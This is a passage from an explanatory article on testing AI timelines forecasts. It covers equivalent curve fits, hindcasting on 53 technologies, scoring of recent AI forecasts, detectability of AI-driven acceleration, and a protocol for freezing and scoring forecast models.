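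Changes like this can shift a forecast about as much as the combined uncertainty in all the inputs. In the uplift example, that uncertainty gives the wait a standard deviation of a factor of about 1.6. Letting AI speed up its own development shortens the wait from 21 months to 14, a factor of 1.5. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, its forecast date for full automation of coding became about three to five years later.

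A modeller can include such choices in a simulation by giving each set of equations a probability. That is better than using one set, but the simulation still covers only the equations that somebody thought of.

### Curves that fit the same data

If sensitivity analysis shows that a projected date depends heavily on one constant, the next step is to check whether that constant is identifiable, meaning that the available data can determine its value.

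In a made-up example, someone measures a time horizon six times over 20 months. One curve through the points is exponential, starting at 9.3 minutes and doubling every 5.2 months. The other is superexponential and starts at 10 minutes. Its first doubling takes 6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Month | Measured | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
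| 0 | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 14 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 12 | 40 minutes | 46 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 16 | 85 minutes | 78 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 20 | 135 minutes | 134 minutes | 144 minutes |
| 30 | – | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 40 | – | 32 hours | 229 hours |
| 50 | – | 122 hours | 11 working years |
| 60 | – | 461 hours | infinite |

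Both curves miss the six measurements by about 10% on average, so the measurements give no reason to prefer either curve. Thirty months after the last measurement, the projections differ by a factor of about 180.

More data would help here if it were equally precise. By month 28 the superexponential curve is 60% higher than the other, far more than the scatter. But METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and an interval that wide could contain both curves until about month 40.

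More data of the wrong kind would not help at all. As with the labour exponents in the uplift model, records from before AI helped with research fit every value of a feedback constant equally well, and records from the start of automation are hardly better. Suppose that AI does a share f of research tasks and that this multiplies research output by (1/(1 − f))^α, as in Kwa's model. (This α is a feedback constant, unrelated to the one in *AI 2027*.)

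If the noise stays the same, the value of an observation for estimating α grows with the square of −ln(1 − f), so one observation at 50% automation is worth about 4,800 observations at 1%. A long, smooth record of AI progress from before 2025 therefore gives little support to any value of a feedback constant, though it can still test other parts of a model, such as the growth of computing power.

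### Hindcasting with 53 technologies

A forecaster can use data from other fields to check how well trends usually continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple method on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They used hindcasting, or backtesting, in which they fitted the trend using only what was known at some past date and compared the forecast with what happened next.

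For each forecast they used the five most recent yearly changes in cost. They repeated this for every possible starting year and for every later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. If m is the number of yearly changes in the fit and t is the number of years ahead, the squared error should grow in proportion to

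t + t²/m

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, which adds more error the further ahead the forecast goes. The table shows the typical error for m = 5, in multiples of a typical yearly shock.

| Years ahead | Error from shocks | Error from the trend | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
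| 20 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data look back. (Having to estimate the size of the shocks from so few points adds some further error.)

Real errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond explained this by letting each shock carry over partly into the next year. The size of the carry-over is hard to estimate. Most cost records were too short to estimate it separately for each technology, so they used one value for all. Averaging the individual estimates gave 0.25, but matching the observed forecast errors required 0.63.

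Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. On the fitted line, a cost that falls by about 39% a year has a typical shock worth 0.8 years of progress. The formula then gives a typical error of two and a half years in the predicted date of a milestone five years away, or about three and a half years with the carry-over. AI timelines models often forecast about as far ahead from a similarly short record, so much narrower intervals need a good justification.

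The comparison has limits. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies because the full record showed no significant improvement. Nuclear electricity, for example, became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out, although Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results did not depend on which data they included. They also found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to the longest they tested, which was 16 yearly changes. For METR's time horizons, however, the short recent trend has so far given better forecasts than the long one.

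Hindcasting can't test a feedback constant if none of the past technologies used in the test sped up its own development the way AI might. It does show how accurately a plain trend forecasts, and a model with feedback should beat that baseline before anyone prefers it.

A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this method with Wright's law, in which costs fall as total production rises. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between two forecasting methods is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

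### Scoring AI forecasts against outcomes

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
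| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

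The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these prize problems in September 2026, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set them, described the problem as apparently settled. Leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

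The scoring helped Todd find two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between it and the older trend. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

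But this is a small sample of five formal forecasts, of which three fell within Todd's intervals and two did not. If these were 80% intervals and the errors were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since faster AI progress raises most of these numbers together. Todd, like most forecasters, also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

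An earlier exercise, reported by Sarma and colleagues, supports the main finding. Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 and found that machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

Scores like these test the projected pace of progress and the forecaster's judgement, but they are a much weaker test of a coupling constant, because benchmark results can exceed a forecast for many reasons. The AI Futures Model's worst miss was more informative because it concerned the feedback itself: the model had assigned a large speed-up from AI less than a 4% chance.

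### How soon acceleration becomes detectable

Even with ideal data, it takes time to tell acceleration from steady growth. Li and colleagues calculated how long it would take an observer with unrealistic advantages, who sees every improvement to AI software as it arrives and knows the initial rate. The observer only has to determine whether improvements keep arriving at that rate or speed up by a known amount each time. The observer decides once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

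The table uses the growth law from the section on returns to research, with ε set to 0.39 and a starting growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decide | Average time left before infinite progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
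| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in 1% steps, the observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time remains. If it comes in doublings, the observer decides when progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start, and has a 5% chance of having less than 0.85 months left.

Small steps help because there are more of them to count. Let ℓ be the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. After k improvements, the two hypotheses differ by kℓ, and the evidence from each waiting time is roughly proportional to k²ℓ². Adding this up over n improvements gives about ℓ²n³/6, so the number needed is

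n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

for a 5% error rate and small ℓ. With 1% steps, ℓ is about 0.0039, and the formula gives 129, almost exactly the 130 in the table.

Real observers know much less. If they have to learn the initial rate from the same record, they need about 1.59 times as many improvements, as suggested by a calculation that Li and colleagues have not fully proved. With 1% steps, that means deciding after about nine months, with seven and a half left. If they don't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed-length test always works, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like steady growth. They first have to choose the weakest acceleration worth detecting. They also can't simply repeat the test after every improvement, since each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

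A monitor with other information might do better. For example, a company can see its own experiments and staff time, while outsiders mostly see finished models.

Detecting the acceleration still leaves the date uncertain. In this model, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, even when every parameter is known. If progress comes in doublings, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. Someone who needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing would have to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The model starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

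### A protocol for testing a timelines model

These methods suggest a practical way to test a model before its milestone arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend several parts of such a test: forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, open code and data where feasible, independent replication with sensitivity analysis, and "red teams" that look for conditions under which a forecast fails. Freezing the model's parameters makes the test comparable to a hindcast.

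1. The modellers publish dated forecasts of quantities that should change before the milestone, with probabilities, and say who will measure each one and how.
2. They publish the code, the data and every input range, and save a version that nobody may change.
3. Independent reviewers run the code, vary the inputs together and try other equations. They also enter a plain trend as a competitor.
4. When results come in, the reviewers score the saved version. The modellers can publish a new version at any time, but it starts a new record and doesn't replace the old one.

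The uplift model can illustrate the first step. The forecasts below use different doubling times with the August 2026 inputs from Lifland and colleagues (a current uplift of 2x and a threshold of 20x).

| Doubling time of the gain | Uplift in February 2027 | Uplift in August 2027 | Uplift reaches 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 4.3x | 11.8x | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 3.3x | 6.3x | May 2028 |
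| 7 months | 2.8x | 4.3x | February 2029 |

By August 2027, even a rough measurement could distinguish the first row from the last. It would be safer to forecast the gain's proportional growth, which stays the same if the measurement exaggerates every gain by a constant factor. Over the twelve months, the gain should grow by a factor of 10.8, 5.3 or 3.3.

Testing a coupling constant requires a conditional forecast. For example, the modellers could state how much faster research will go if coding, and with it all research labour, becomes 6.3 times as fast while computing power for experiments stays on trend. Labour exponents of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7 give speedups of 1.7x, 2.7x and 3.6x. Such a forecast tests the constant even if the uplift arrives earlier or later than expected, whereas a missed date alone could result from an error in any parameter.

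The choice of quantities also matters, because some measures, such as FrontierMath now that scores are above 90%, can no longer distinguish fast progress from very fast progress. A published forecast can also influence its own outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which Gordon Moore described as more or less self-fulfilling because chip companies adopted it as a schedule. Companies can likewise treat a benchmark as a target, which is a reason to keep the details of some measurements secret until scoring.

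Several forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, a 24-month question written today would be settled only after that milestone, so the most useful forecasts are those that reviewers can score within about six months. However, good results on these short-term questions don't guarantee good long-term forecasts.
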